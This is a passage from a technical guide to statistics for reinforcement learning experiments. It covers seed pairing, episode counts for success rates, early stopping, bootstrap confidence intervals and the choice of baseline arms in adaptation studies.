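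The variance formula also assumes that the episodes of one policy are independent, which is true only if the tester resets the scene between them. *HolidayFactory 1.0* (2026), a simulator of industrial work, does not reset the scene between jobs, so a dropped part can obstruct later ones. If the results of any two jobs in a run have a correlation of r, then m jobs estimate the average as precisely as m/(1 + (m − 1)r) independent jobs would. With r = 0.1, a run of 100 jobs is equivalent to about nine independent jobs.

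### Pairing runs by seed

The table of detectable effects has a separate column for paired runs because pairing can remove part of the variation between seeds. In a paired comparison, the team trains both methods with each seed, subtracts one return from the other, and analyses the n differences. If both methods have standard deviation σ and their returns have a correlation of ρ across seeds, the standard deviation of the differences is

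s_diff = σ √(2(1 − ρ))

Thirty pairs of runs can detect a mean difference of 0.53 standard deviations of the paired differences. If σ is the standard deviation of each method's results across seeds, that equals 0.75σ when the two methods' results are uncorrelated, 0.53σ when their correlation is 0.5, and 0.24σ when it is 0.9. Pairing therefore helps only to the extent that sharing a seed makes both methods do well or badly together.

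Sharma (2025), in *When Does Pairing Seeds Reduce Variance?*, measured the correlation between results from paired seeds in a simulated economy where a government and 100 households all learn their behaviour. One version of the government could set taxes, and the other could also pay every household a basic income. Sharma trained both versions with the same 22 seeds for each of three government objectives. The correlation ranged from 0.68 to 0.99, depending on the objective and the outcome.

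The next table shows the effect of adding the basic income when the government's objective combined economic output with equality. Sharma calculated both intervals from the same 44 runs, so the estimates are identical and only the treatment of the seeds differs. (The Gini coefficient measures inequality, with 0 meaning complete equality.)

| Outcome | Estimated effect | 95% interval, paired | 95% interval, treated as independent |
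|---|---|---|---|
| Gini coefficient of wealth | −0.039 | −0.052 to −0.027 | −0.097 to 0.018 |
| Gini coefficient of income | −0.022 | −0.044 to 0.000 | −0.077 to 0.033 |
| Taxes as a share of output | 0.045 | 0.008 to 0.081 | −0.058 to 0.147 |
| Output per person (100,000s) | −0.9 | −3.1 to 1.3 | −23.1 to 21.2 |

For wealth inequality, the independent interval is 4.6 times as wide as the paired one. To match the paired interval without pairing, a team would need about 21 times as many runs, or more than 900.

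Sharma's explanation is that training settles into one of a few tax regimes, that the seed largely determines which one, and that the basic income changes the outcome only slightly within it. In support, adding the basic income typically changed output per person for the same seed by less than 15% of the typical gap between seeds. This evidence comes from one simulator and one kind of change, so it doesn't justify assuming a correlation of 0.9 elsewhere without measuring it.

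Giving two agents the same seed often fails to correlate their results. Patterson and colleagues give an example on PuddleWorld in which two agents have networks of different sizes and a single global seed controls all the randomness. The larger network uses more random numbers for its initial weights, so the two random sequences are out of step by the time the program picks a starting position, and the agents start in different places. Using separate seeds for the agent and the environment fixes this.

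Even then, the two runs can diverge as training amplifies small differences. Adaptation methods allow stronger pairing, because a team can start every variant from the same pre-trained policy.

A paired analysis is valid whether or not the results correlate, but it can have less power when there are few seeds, because it estimates the spread from only n differences instead of 2n returns. Based on the t distribution, pairing three seeds gives more power than independent runs only if the correlation ρ is above about 0.56. This threshold falls to about 0.28 with five seeds, 0.12 with ten and 0.03 with thirty. If the correlation is negative, pairing reduces power at any number of seeds. The team should choose between the paired and independent analyses before it sees the results, or it will be tempted to report whichever interval is narrower.

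### How many episodes a success rate needs

Many robot tests record only success or failure, so each episode gives little information. *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* (Abuelsamen, 2026) surveyed 113 methods for controlling robot hands. Among the 39 papers that reported the number of physical trials per condition, the most common number was 10 and the median was 15.

Abuelsamen's survey recommends about 100 episodes for each reported success rate. The number comes from the Wilson interval, a confidence interval for proportions that stays between 0% and 100%. The interval is widest at a success rate of 50%, where it extends 20 percentage points either way with 21 episodes, 15 with 39, 10 with 93 and 5 with 381. Abuelsamen treats 10 points as the coarsest precision worth reporting and rounds 93 up to 100. With 100 episodes, an observed rate of 80% has an interval of 71% to 87%.

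For comparing two policies, the survey recommends 57 matched pairs to detect a difference of twenty points. In each pair, both policies start from the same conditions. McNemar's test then uses only the discordant pairs, in which one policy succeeds and the other fails. The number of pairs required is

n_pairs = [z_α/2 √π + z_β √(π − δ²)]² / δ²

where δ is the difference between the success rates and π is the share of pairs that are discordant. The figure of 57 assumes success rates of 50% and 70%, a 5% false-alarm rate, 80% power, and π = 0.3.

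| Share of discordant pairs | Pairs needed for a twenty-point difference |
|---|---|
| 0.2 | 37 |
| 0.3 | 57 |
| 0.4 | 77 |
| 0.5 | 96 |

At a disagreement rate of 0.5, matching has no benefit, because two unrelated policies with these success rates would disagree that often. The same comparison takes 93 independent episodes per policy, or 186 in total, compared with 114 for the 57 matched pairs.

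The value of 0.3 is an assumption, and Abuelsamen notes that published work on robot hands does not report this share. A value of 0.3 may be too low for some robots. In *Distilling Instructions into Weights* (2026), a study of direct edits to a robot policy's weights, two runs of the same edited policy on the same seeds disagreed on 18 of 64 episodes, or 28%. For two policies that really differ by twenty points on such a system, planning for 0.4 or 0.5 seems safer.

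Smaller differences need far more episodes. With the same false-alarm rate and power, distinguishing success rates of 60% and 70% takes about 356 independent episodes per policy, by the usual formula for comparing two proportions. In *Cracking Mobile Manipulation* (2026), adding one component to a robot system raised its success rate from 19% to 25% over 100 matched pairs of episodes. The new version succeeded in eight pairs where the old one failed, and failed in two where the old one succeeded. McNemar's test gives p = 0.109, so the gain could easily be chance. If the two versions still had different outcomes in 10% of pairs, confirming a true gain of six points would take about 216 pairs.

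*Robot Learning as an Empirical Science* (2024) makes the same point with a pancake task. One policy succeeded in 15 of 18 attempts and another in 11 of 17, so the two could plausibly have been equally good. With ten times as many attempts at the same success rates, that was no longer plausible.

Repeating an episode from the same starting conditions adds less information than running one from a new starting position. *Does a Learned Corrector Beat a Simple Retreat?* (2026) ran three pairs of episodes for each test seed. McNemar's test treats these pairs as independent, so its p-values can be too small. The study therefore relied on intervals that keep the repeats of each seed together.

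These counts apply to comparing two particular trained policies. In a comparison of methods, each policy's success rate is one of the n scores.

### Choices to fix in advance

Several decisions can change the result of a comparison if they are made after the data are in, so the team should write them down before the first run. The most important is the primary metric, the number used to judge whether the method improved. Two candidates are the final return and the average return over training. A method that learns fast but ends lower can win on average return and lose on final return.

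The maximum length of an episode is also part of the metric. Patterson and colleagues ran an algorithm called EQRC on Mountain Car with limits of 200, 500 and 10,000 steps. The short limits made its average look better and its runs look more alike, because they cut off episodes in which the car was stuck for a long time. The choice between a mean and an interquartile mean can matter as much. With 30 runs, an interquartile mean drops the seven lowest scores, so a method could fail completely in seven runs without affecting the result.

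Making more comparisons also requires more seeds. If a team compares five variants with one baseline and wants to keep the chance of any false alarm at 5%, it can use the simplest correction, Bonferroni's, and test each variant at the 1% level. In the sample-size formula, z_α/2 then rises from 1.96 to 2.58, and each method needs about 49% more runs. Patterson and colleagues suggest testing fewer methods where possible.

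The final test must use different seeds from those used for tuning, because picking the best of several variants inflates its score. The seed itself should not be tuned. Teams usually try all the settings on a few seeds each, pick the best, and then retrain it with many new seeds.

Patterson and colleagues call this procedure reasonable but warn that the first stage can pick a mediocre setting by chance. The second stage then estimates that setting's performance very precisely, and the narrow interval does not reflect the chance that a better setting was available. Their alternative is to train about ten runs for every setting, resample those runs many times, and pick the best setting in each resample, so that the spread of the winning scores includes the uncertainty about which setting is best.

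The alternative is also biased, because the average winning score over many resamples cannot be lower than the best average in the original data, which luck has already inflated. New seeds are safer for the number used to decide the comparison.

The baseline needs as much tuning as the new method. Patterson and colleagues demonstrate this on Lunar Lander, a simulated landing task. They present ordinary Q-learning with a neural network as a new algorithm, "DeepQ", and compare it with a freely available DQN program whose default settings came from a different task. DeepQ looks much better until they retune DQN for Lunar Lander, which greatly improves DQN's performance.

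At a minimum, they recommend trying the same number of hyperparameter combinations for every method. If the new method has two hyperparameters and the baseline has one, the team could try three values of one and two of the other for the new method, which gives six combinations, and six values for the baseline. They also advise erring in the baseline's favour, because researchers know their own method better and have usually spent months on it. Another safeguard is to use a task on which the baseline's inventors reported good results, since they had every reason to tune it well there.

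### Stopping early without fooling oneself

Adding seeds until the interval excludes zero is a common but invalid way to choose their number, because each check is another chance of a false alarm. Suppose a team checks the 95% interval after every three seeds and stops when it excludes zero or at 30 seeds. If the method has no effect, the team has ten chances of a false alarm, and the overall rate is about 19% instead of 5%. With twenty evenly spaced checks, the rate is about 25%. With no upper limit on the number of seeds, the interval will eventually exclude zero even if the method does nothing.

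Stopping this way also exaggerates real gains, since the team tends to stop when the estimate happens to be high. Fixing the number of seeds in advance avoids both problems. If the result is inconclusive, the team can report that or plan a new experiment with new seeds.

Fixing the number of seeds in advance can waste runs when the gain turns out to be large. Sequential tests let a team check the results partway through and stop early. They apply a stricter threshold at each check than a single test would, which keeps the overall false-alarm rate at the chosen level. The team has to set the schedule of checks and the maximum number of runs beforehand.

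AdaStop, a method by Mathieu and colleagues, adds training seeds only until there is enough evidence to compare the methods. In their example, the team trains five policies with each method, tests for a difference, and adds five more of each if the evidence is insufficient, up to 30. AdaStop uses a permutation test, which shuffles the method labels many times and counts how often the shuffled groups differ as much as the real ones. On HalfCheetah, five runs per method were enough to show that SAC beats PPO. On Hopper, ten were enough to show that SAC beats DDPG and TRPO, but the test found no difference between SAC and PPO after all 30.

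Mathieu and colleagues overstate their result when they describe SAC and PPO as performing equally on Hopper. Even an ordinary test with 30 runs per algorithm misses a difference of 0.74 standard deviations one time in five, and smaller differences more often. With small samples, their method's guarantee covers differences between whole score distributions, so it could detect a difference in spread between two algorithms with the same average. Their method also handles only one task at a time.

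For robot trials that end in success or failure, *Is Your Imitation Learning Policy Better than Mine?* (2025) presents STEP, a sequential test. The tester chooses a maximum number of trials and a false-alarm rate, such as 100 trials and 5%, and can stop early if one policy is clearly better.

Small differences are still hard to detect with early stopping. For one hard case, the STEP study calculated how well an ideal test could perform if it were designed using the true success rates. With 200 trials per policy, that test had only about a 50% chance of detecting the difference, and it needed 500 trials per policy to reach 80%.

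Scoring partial progress can save more trials than early stopping alone. A policy that completes 90% of a task and one that never moves both have a success rate of zero, although the first is better. Abuelsamen cites work by Snyder and colleagues in which establishing a difference took 80 trials with success-or-failure scoring and 18 with a graded score. As with the other choices, the team has to write the grading rules before the test.

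A team that stops early also needs a different interval. The ordinary 95% interval assumes a fixed number of runs and loses its coverage when the team uses the results to decide when to stop. Abuelsamen recommends reporting a confidence sequence instead, a series of intervals with one for each possible stopping point. There is a 95% probability that all of these intervals contain the true value at once. They are wider than ordinary intervals for the same number of runs.

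## Computing a bootstrap interval over 30 seeds

The team now has 30 scores for each method and needs an interval for the difference between the methods. The bootstrap treats each method's 30 runs as a stand-in for all the runs that method could produce. A program draws new sets of 30 runs from them with replacement, so some runs appear several times in a set and others not at all. The variation in the average across these sets approximates how much it would vary if the team repeated the experiment with new training seeds.

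### The algorithm

For one task, the calculation has five steps.

1. Average the test returns of each training run, so that every run has exactly one score. Colas, Sigaud and Oudeyer (2019), in *A Hitchhiker's Guide to Statistical Comparisons of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, give 20 test episodes per run as an example.
2. Draw as many runs as there are in the data, with replacement.
3. Compute the statistic, such as the difference between the two averages, on the drawn runs.
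4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 about 10,000 times.
5. Sort the results and read off the 2.5th and 97.5th percentiles. These are the ends of the 95% percentile interval.

In pseudocode, with `new` and `old` holding one score per training run:

```
PAIRED (run i of both methods shares seed i)
repeat 10,000 times:
    idx = n seed numbers drawn from 1..n with replacement
    record stat(new[idx]) - stat(old[idx])

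UNPAIRED
repeat 10,000 times:
    a = len(new) scores drawn from new with replacement
    b = len(old) scores drawn from old with replacement
    record stat(a) - stat(b)

interval = 2.5th and 97.5th percentiles of the recorded values
```

The paired version draws seed numbers, so each drawn seed brings both of its scores along. For the mean, this is the same as resampling the 30 paired differences. For an interquartile mean it is not, because the difference between two interquartile means usually differs from the interquartile mean of the differences. (On a benchmark with several tasks, the program resamples the runs of each task separately.)

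More resamples make the interval more repeatable, but they don't reduce the uncertainty that comes from having only 30 runs. From one execution of the program to the next, each end of the interval varies by about 8% of the standard error with 1,000 resamples, about 3% with 10,000, and less than 1% with 100,000. Five runs allow only 126 different resamples, so most of the 10,000 would be duplicates.

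### An example with 30 differences

This example uses invented numbers. A team trains a baseline and a new method with the same 30 seeds and subtracts the returns. The 30 paired differences have a mean of +4 points and a standard deviation of 15. The bootstrap distribution of the mean is then close to a bell curve with a standard deviation of

15 × √(29/30) / √30 ≈ 2.7

The 95% interval is about 4 ± 1.96 × 2.7, or −1.3 to 9.3, so the data are compatible with anything from a loss of about one point to a gain of about nine.

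If the team had checked the results after the first five seeds, whose differences had a mean of +12 and a standard deviation of 8, the same calculation would have given an interval of about 5.7 to 18.3. That interval excludes zero, which the 30-seed interval includes, and it also excludes the final estimate of +4. By chance, the first five differences were higher and less spread out than the other 25, which average only +2.4 with a standard deviation of about 16.

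If the true standard deviation is 15 points, five differences will have a standard deviation of 8 or less by chance about 11% of the time. The classical t interval for the first five differences would have shown much more uncertainty, but it runs from 2.1 to 21.9 and so still excludes zero.

### Why the interval is too narrow with few seeds

*How Many Random Seeds?* found that the bootstrap gave too many false positives with five runs per group. *What Teachers Should Know about the Bootstrap* (2014) explains why. For symmetric data, a percentile interval is roughly the classical interval with two changes that both make it narrower.

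One change is in the standard deviation. The classical formula divides the squared deviations by n − 1, while resampling in effect divides them by n. That makes the bootstrap standard error too small by a factor of √((n − 1)/n), which is 11% with five runs and 2% with 30. The other change is in the multiplier. A percentile interval in effect uses 1.96 whatever the number of runs, while the t interval uses 2.776 for five runs and 2.045 for 30. Together they give

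percentile width / t width ≈ (1.96 / t) × √((n − 1)/n)

The next table shows this ratio and the resulting coverage, the share of intervals that contain the true mean. Both columns assume the scores follow a bell curve. The last column shows a separate problem that arises when a method fails on one training run in ten.

| Seeds | Width relative to the t interval | Coverage of the "95%" percentile interval | Chance that the seeds include no failure |
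|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.38 | 75% | 73% |
| 5 | 0.63 | 84% | 59% |
| 10 | 0.82 | 90% | 35% |
| 20 | 0.91 | 93% | 12% |
| 30 | 0.94 | 94% | 4% |

The interval from three runs is the range of the data, so it misses the true median only if all three values fall on the same side of it. For any continuous distribution, this happens 25% of the time, so the coverage is 75%. If the distribution is also symmetric, the coverage for the mean is 75% too.

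The interval can be much worse when the scores are skewed. If none of three runs fails, the interval covers only successful returns, and it lies entirely above the true mean if failures lower that mean enough. Choosing different percentiles can't prevent this, because the mean of a resample always lies within the range of the observed scores.

*What Teachers Should Know about the Bootstrap* mentions an expanded percentile interval, which corrects the width by using more extreme percentiles. To match the width of the t interval on symmetric data, it would use the 1.9th and 98.1th percentiles with 30 runs, and roughly the 0.1th and 99.9th with five. The percentiles for five runs lie almost at the smallest and largest observed scores.

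### BCa, studentized and t intervals

Two other versions of the bootstrap use the same resamples differently. BCa, short for bias-corrected and accelerated, replaces the 2.5th and 97.5th percentiles with others that depend on the data:

percentile = Φ( z₀ + (z₀ + z) / (1 − a(z₀ + z)) )

Here z is −1.96 for the lower end and +1.96 for the upper end, and Φ gives the probability below a point on the standard bell curve. The bias correction z₀ depends on the share of resampled statistics that fall below the observed one. The acceleration a measures how the standard error changes with the true value. For a mean, a is the skewness of the scores divided by 6√n. When z₀ and a are both zero, the formula returns the usual percentiles, so BCa corrects for skew but does little to widen intervals that are too narrow on symmetric data.

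The studentized bootstrap, also called the bootstrap-t, does address it. For each resample, the program computes

t* = (mean of the resample − observed mean) / standard error of the resample

It then builds the interval like a classical one, but takes the multipliers from the percentiles of t* instead of from a standard table:

observed mean − t*₉₇.₅ × SE to observed mean − t*₂.₅ × SE

SE is the standard error of the original data. Because the standard error varies from resample to resample, t* has heavier tails than a normal distribution, which widens the interval when there are few runs. An interquartile mean has no simple formula for its standard error, so the program may have to estimate it with a second bootstrap inside each resample.

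A second invented example shows how far the versions can differ. A new method beats the baseline by exactly 10 points on 28 of 30 seeds. On each of the other two, it fails to learn and loses by 65 points, so the mean difference is +5 points.

| Method | 95% interval for the mean difference |
|---|---|
| t interval | −2.1 to 12.1 |
| Percentile bootstrap | −2.5 to 10.0 |
| BCa bootstrap | about −5 to 10 |
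| Studentized bootstrap | no lower limit, up to 10.0 |
| Wilson interval for the failure rate, converted | −6.0 to 8.6 |

The last row is a check on the other intervals. If these are the only two possible outcomes and the failure rate is p, the mean difference is 10 − 75p. Two failures in 30 runs give a Wilson interval of 1.8% to 21.3% for p, which corresponds to −6.0 to 8.6 for the mean difference. Compared with this interval, the t and percentile intervals understate how bad the method could be. The t interval also extends past 10, the largest possible gain. Of the four general methods, BCa comes closest to the Wilson-based interval.

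The studentized version doesn't work in this case. About 13% of the resamples contain neither failure, so all 30 values in each are equal, the standard error is zero and t* is infinite. A program will return an error or an absurd lower limit.

Published simulations show the same trade-off between coverage and length. *Bootstrap confidence intervals* (2024) compared five methods and found that the studentized one had the best coverage but was likely to produce extremely long intervals. For the mean, a simple interval based on a bell curve covered the true value almost as often. The differences between methods shrank as the samples grew. Intervals for a standard deviation were much wider than those for a mean and still had lower coverage, which matters to a team trying to show that its method trains more consistently.

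*Quantifying Uncertainty* (2024) reports that earlier comparisons often recommend BCa, except for the mean, where the studentized bootstrap does better. In some of these comparisons, BCa performed poorly in small samples. The review found only a few cases in which a classical interval beat the best bootstrap version, including some with samples of 13 to 20.

Another possible repair is the double bootstrap, which draws further resamples from each resample to estimate how often the interval misses, then adjusts the interval to compensate. *Double-bootstrap methods that use a single double-bootstrap simulation* (2014) found that this brought the coverage of nominal 90% intervals for means closer to 90% with samples of 20 and 40. The extra computation is trivial for 30 numbers. However, *Calibrated Percentile Double Bootstrap For Robust Linear Regression Inference* (2015) found that a studentized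 form can behave erratically in small samples, because some resamples have a standard error close to zero. The same problem arises in the example with two failures.

With 30 seeds and no sign of failures, the choice of interval matters little. In the example with a mean of +4, the t interval runs from −1.6 to 9.6 and the percentile bootstrap interval from −1.3 to 9.3. With ten seeds or fewer and roughly symmetric scores, the t interval is better for a mean. When some runs fail outright, BCa is better than the plain percentile interval, but the number of failures is more informative than any interval for the mean. The team should name the version in its plan, because otherwise it could compute all four intervals from the same data and report whichever one excludes zero.

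### Simulated false alarms with two groups

Colas and colleagues, who also wrote *How Many Random Seeds?*, tested the unpaired bootstrap much more widely in the *Hitchhiker's Guide*. They drew scores for two imaginary methods from bell-shaped, two-peaked and strongly skewed distributions. They also used real scores from 192 training runs each of SAC and TD3, another common algorithm, on HalfCheetah. To count false alarms, they gave both methods the same true average and compared six tests at the 5% level, repeating each simulation 1,000 times.

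Colas and colleagues found that the bootstrap gave far too many false alarms unless there were more than about 40 runs per method. They advise against using it with fewer than 50 and recommend Welch's t-test instead, which had fewer false alarms and similar power.

The next table gives their power results, the share of simulations in which each test reported a difference when the true gain was half a standard deviation and both methods had bell-shaped scores.

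| Runs per method | Welch's t-test | Bootstrap test |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2% | 30% |
| 3 | 5% | 23% |
| 5 | 9% | 21% |
| 10 | 19% | 26% |
| 20 | 34% | 38% |
| 30 | 48% | 51% |
| 50 | 69% | 72% |
| 100 | 94% | 95% |

The bootstrap seems to detect more gains with two runs than with five. A sound test does not become less sensitive with more data, so most of the bootstrap's apparent detections with two runs must come from intervals that are too narrow.

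Banning the bootstrap below 50 runs looks too strict for a team with 30. On bell-shaped scores, the narrowness formula implies a false-alarm rate of about 12% with five runs per method, 8% with ten and 6% with 30. The simulated results fit this estimate. A false-alarm rate of 6% instead of 5% would raise the detection rate at 30 runs by about three percentage points, which is the gap in the table. A cautious team can report Welch's interval beside the bootstrap interval.

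Skew is a harder problem, and a t-test does not solve it. In one simulation, one method had bell-shaped scores and the other had skewed scores with twice the standard deviation. All the tests that compare means then gave false alarms about 10% of the time, even with large samples. Two rank-based tests did even worse in comparisons of this kind, and their error rates grew as runs were added. Colas and colleagues advise testing at the 1% level when in doubt, so that the real false-alarm rate stays below 5%. This corresponds to using a 99% interval.

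### What each resample draws

The bootstrap can measure only the variation that its resamples reproduce, so the meaning of the interval depends on the resampling unit, which is the item drawn each time. For a claim about training methods, that unit has to be the training run.

A common mistake is to pool all the test episodes and resample them as if they were independent. Bjorck and colleagues' variances for the simulated walking task show how much this matters, because returns there differ far more between runs than between episodes. The table applies to the average return of one method over 30 runs.

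| Test episodes per run | Half-width, resampling runs | Half-width, pooling episodes | Coverage of the pooled interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 101 | 32 | 47% |
| 100 | 101 | 10 | 16% |
| 1,000 | 101 | 3 | 5% |

Testing each run on more episodes narrows the pooled interval but doesn't noticeably improve the estimate. With 1,000 episodes per run, a nominal 95% interval misses the method's true average 95% of the time.

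*Temporal-Causal Inference for Reinforcement Learning via Automata Learning* avoids this mistake. In one of its tasks, an agent has to visit certain sites in the right order to trigger a simulated patient's recovery. Ordinary Q-learning succeeded in 42.2% of 2,500 test episodes, 50 from each of 50 training seeds. Treating the episodes as independent would give a margin of about 2 percentage points. But the policies differed greatly between seeds. Of the 50 policies, 16 triggered recovery in at most 15% of their episodes, while half triggered it in most of theirs. If every policy had either always or never succeeded, the right margin would be about 14 points. The study computes the success rate from all the episodes but computes the interval by resampling the 50 training seeds, so the interval reflects these differences.

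A narrow interval around zero can also be informative. In the same study, the new method has to infer the hidden cause of the recovery, while one baseline observes the relevant information from the start. Both methods scored about 84. Over 50 seed pairs, the new method's final return was 0.1 points lower than the baseline's, with an interval of −0.3 to +0.1, so the missing information reduced its return very little.

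Some experiments can eliminate episode noise. Liu and Jing (2026), in *When Do Options Help?*, studied Option-Critic, an algorithm that learns several sub-policies, called options, and a rule for switching between them. Their main task is a small grid with 104 open cells, so they could calculate each policy's expected number of steps to the goal exactly, without running test episodes. Their intervals, computed from 350 seeds per condition with 100,000 paired resamples of the seeds, therefore reflect only the randomness of training.

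Halfway through training, they copied each agent and made one copy take random actions 10% of the time within its options. With a single option, the random actions shortened the path in the final test on all 350 seeds, by an average of 251 steps with an interval of 243 to 260. With eight options, they lengthened the path by an average of 3.9 steps, with an interval of 2.1 to 5.7. Thirty seeds would have been plenty to detect the first effect. For the second, 30 seeds with the same spread would have given a margin of about six steps either way, too wide to tell whether the random actions lengthened or shortened the path.

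In another comparison from the study, results were available only as averages over blocks of 35 seeds, so the program drew ten blocks instead of 350 seeds. Averaging within blocks loses little information about the mean, but a percentile interval from ten blocks is only about 0.82 times as wide as a t interval. In one condition, the learned switching rule took 5.0% more steps than a simple fixed rule, with an interval of 0.3% to 11.2%. Correcting for the small number of blocks widens the interval to roughly −1% to 12%, so the result is less certain than one might expect from 350 seeds.

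Resampling episodes is correct for a claim about particular checkpoints. In *PonderPounce-WM*, Jung, Choi and colleagues (2026) compared versions of a robot controller on 800 test episodes, 50 in each of 16 simulated tasks. They ran every checkpoint three times on each episode, averaged the three results, and resampled the 800 paired differences. One version succeeded 67.4% of the time and another 64.0%, and the interval for the difference excluded zero.

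Jung and colleagues state that their intervals "do not cover training seeds". Their result is good evidence that one checkpoint is better than the other on such tasks, but weaker evidence that its design is better. If each design's success rate varied across training runs with a standard deviation of 2.5 points, two checkpoints of the same design would typically differ by about as much as these two did.

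Seeds can be nested in adaptation experiments. Suppose a team trains six walking policies and then adapts each one with five seeds. Of the 30 adapted policies, those that started from the same original policy are likely to resemble one another. To support a claim about walking policies in general, each resample should draw six original policies with replacement and keep all five adaptations of each. The resulting interval has the same weaknesses as any bootstrap interval computed from six samples.

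### The hierarchical bootstrap

A hierarchical bootstrap draws training runs with replacement, then draws test episodes with replacement within each drawn run. This is better than pooling the episodes from all runs because it keeps each run's episodes together.

For an average return, the second step is usually unnecessary. Each run's average already contains the luck of its episodes, so resampling the averages accounts for both sources of variation. Drawing episodes again counts the episode noise roughly twice:

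Var(hierarchical) ≈ s_train²/n + 2 × s_episode²/(n m)

On the reaching task of Bjorck and colleagues, where results vary more between episodes than between runs, this makes the interval more than 10% too wide with 30 runs of 10 episodes each. With 100 episodes per run, it makes almost no difference. Resampling whole runs with all their episodes is simpler and also works for other statistics.

The second level cannot make up for a lack of training runs either. In *How Much, Then Where*, Ma, Sun and colleagues (2026) trained language models to act in three text-based environments: household tasks (ALFWorld), online shopping (WebShop) and simple science experiments (ScienceWorld). They trained their new method and a baseline with the same three seeds. For each interval, they resampled 10,000 times, each time drawing three seeds and then test items within each seed. The next table compares their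 intervals with t intervals calculated from the three differences per environment. All figures are in percentage points of success.

| Environment | Mean gain | Range over the three seeds | Hierarchical bootstrap | t interval over seeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld | 2.2 | 1.4 to 3.0 | 0.8 to 3.8 | 0.3 to 4.1 |
| WebShop | 2.4 | 1.4 to 3.4 | 0.9 to 4.2 | −0.2 to 5.0 |
| ScienceWorld | 4.2 | 3.7 to 4.6 | 2.2 to 6.4 | 3.1 to 5.3 |

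An ordinary percentile bootstrap over the seeds would give the range in the third column. Resampling test items as well as seeds widens the intervals, but on WebShop the hierarchical interval still excludes zero, while the t interval includes it. Ma and colleagues call the coverage of their intervals "approximate" because three seeds allow so few distinct resamples.

On ScienceWorld, the hierarchical interval is wider than the t interval. All three seeds were tested on the same 540 episodes, so an unusually favourable set of episodes would raise all three differences together and would not show up in the spread between them. The t interval therefore describes new training runs on those 540 episodes, while the hierarchical interval is also meant to account for new episodes. When all policies are tested on the same episodes, it is better to draw one set of episodes per resample and use it for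 every drawn run.

Ma and colleagues put most weight on a simpler fact: the new method won all nine comparisons of seed and environment. If the method had no effect anywhere and the comparisons were independent, that would happen about 0.2% of the time. This is good evidence that the method helps, though three seeds leave the size of the gain in any one environment uncertain.

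## Deciding whether an adaptation method's gain survives

A correct interval can still support the wrong conclusion if the comparison is too simple. Suppose further training with a new feedback signal makes the damaged ant walk better than it did right after the damage. The signal may have helped, or the ant may just have needed more practice with its damaged leg. Telling these explanations apart takes several baselines.

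### The comparison arms

Researchers call each condition in such an experiment an arm. A team that adapts the ant with a learned feedback signal would ideally compare its method with four others.

| Arm | What the ant gets | What the comparison shows |
|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | The original policy on the damaged body | Whether adapting is better than doing nothing |
| Same budget, no signal | Equally long further training, with the original reward only | Whether extra data and computation explain the gain |
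| Shuffled signal | The same signal values, attached to the wrong pieces of behaviour | Whether any added variation in the reward would have helped as much |
| True conditions known | A controller that receives the exact damage as an input | How much room for improvement there is |

Leaving the policy alone is sometimes the best choice. In *When Policies Cannot Be Retrained*, Hossain, Basher and colleagues (2026) steered fixed policies towards new goals by blending their actions with those of a second network. Across 12 combinations of robot task and goal, the blend helped in four, made no clear difference in five and hurt in three. All three losses were on a goal that mainly rewarded speed, which the original policies already pursued well. Each comparison used the best-scoring version of the blend, so these counts probably overstate the benefit of adaptation. Each comparison also used only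 25 episodes per method, so there could be moderate effects in the five unclear cases.

A comparison with the unadapted model can also favour adaptation. In *AdaJEPA*, Wang, Bounou and colleagues (2026) updated a robot's predictive model as the robot acted, which nearly doubled its success rate at pushing objects of unfamiliar shapes. They averaged results over three sets of 50 test episodes rather than over training runs, so the gain applies only to the models they trained.

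A shuffled signal should keep everything about the real signal except its link to what is being scored. *Self-Improvement with Auxiliary Rewards* (2026), a study of language models, used random scores as a control but explains that they are not ideal because they have a different spread from the real scores and fewer ties. Computing the real scores and permuting them among comparable answers to the same prompt gives a closer match. For the ant, this would mean permuting the scores among clips of the same task.

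*When Is a Learned Command Adapter Worth It?* (2026) uses a related control for an adapter that adjusts the commands sent to walking policies. A program picks the preferred adjustment at random and hides it from the adapter, so the adapter has nothing to learn and any gain the analysis reports is a false alarm. The study cites these controls to support 1% as the smallest gain that justifies using the adapter.

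When an adaptation method fails to help, the result is hard to interpret without a comparison controller tuned to the true conditions, because there may have been nothing to gain. In *History, Adaptation, and Hidden Gain*, Pagadala (2026) tested controllers that adjust light to bring 64 simulated light-sensitive neurons to a target firing rate. At 1.2 times the normal sensitivity, a fixed linear model that was not given the neurons' sensitivity had an average error of 3.40 Hz. Letting the model adapt, still without that information, lowered the error to 1.07 Hz, close to the 1.05 Hz of a conventional controller tuned to the true sensitivity.

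An adaptive model can beat such a reference. At normal sensitivity, Pagadala's adaptive model had an error of 0.97 Hz, lower than the reference's 1.08 Hz, because the reference was only the best controller of one simple type.

### An adaptation study with 30 seeds

Vicco Zarate and Vicco (2026), in *Mitigating Catastrophic Forgetting with Physics-Indexed Specialist Memory*, trained every version of an adaptive agent with the same 30 seeds. In the main task, CartPole, the agent balances a pole on a moving cart. Gravity and the pole's weight and length change without warning, and an agent that adapts to the new physics may forget how to handle the old.

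The agent improves a population of small neural networks by mutation and selection. It has three optional parts. Failure-driven search tests more networks when results are poor. An archive stores networks that worked well. A detector detects changes in the physics and files each archived network under the physics it suited.

Vicco Zarate and Vicco trained the agent in three environments, froze its networks, and tested it in those three and two new ones. An episode counted as a success if the pole stayed up for at least 475 of 500 steps. The full agent succeeded in 83.2% of episodes and the bare agent in 38.5%. The next table shows four of the seven planned comparisons.

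| Part added | Added to | Change in success rate, percentage points | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failure-driven search | Bare agent | +24.8 | 14.3 to 35.2 |
| Archive | Bare agent | −13.8 | −25.0 to −2.5 |
| Archive | Agent with search | −4.4 | −13.0 to 4.3 |
| Detector | Agent with search and archive | +24.3 | 13.5 to 35.1 |

The gain from failure-driven search shows why a comparison needs an arm with an equal budget of simulator steps. Every version trained for the same number of episodes, but the search also uses simulator steps to test candidates. The agent with search used about 4.5 million steps and the bare agent about 0.27 million, so having about 17 times as much experience may explain much of the gain.

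The detector comparison is fairer, because the two versions differ by less than 1% in training steps. But besides recognising the physics, the detector also lets the archive grow from five networks to about 16 and resets some of the agent's running statistics after each change.

In a further test that isolated one component much better, Vicco Zarate and Vicco kept the trained archives and replaced only the rule that chooses which archived network acts. A simpler rule lowered the success rate by 24.0 points, with an interval of 15.1 to 32.8, and did worse on 29 of the 30 seeds. Training was identical in both arms, so the choice rule must explain the difference.

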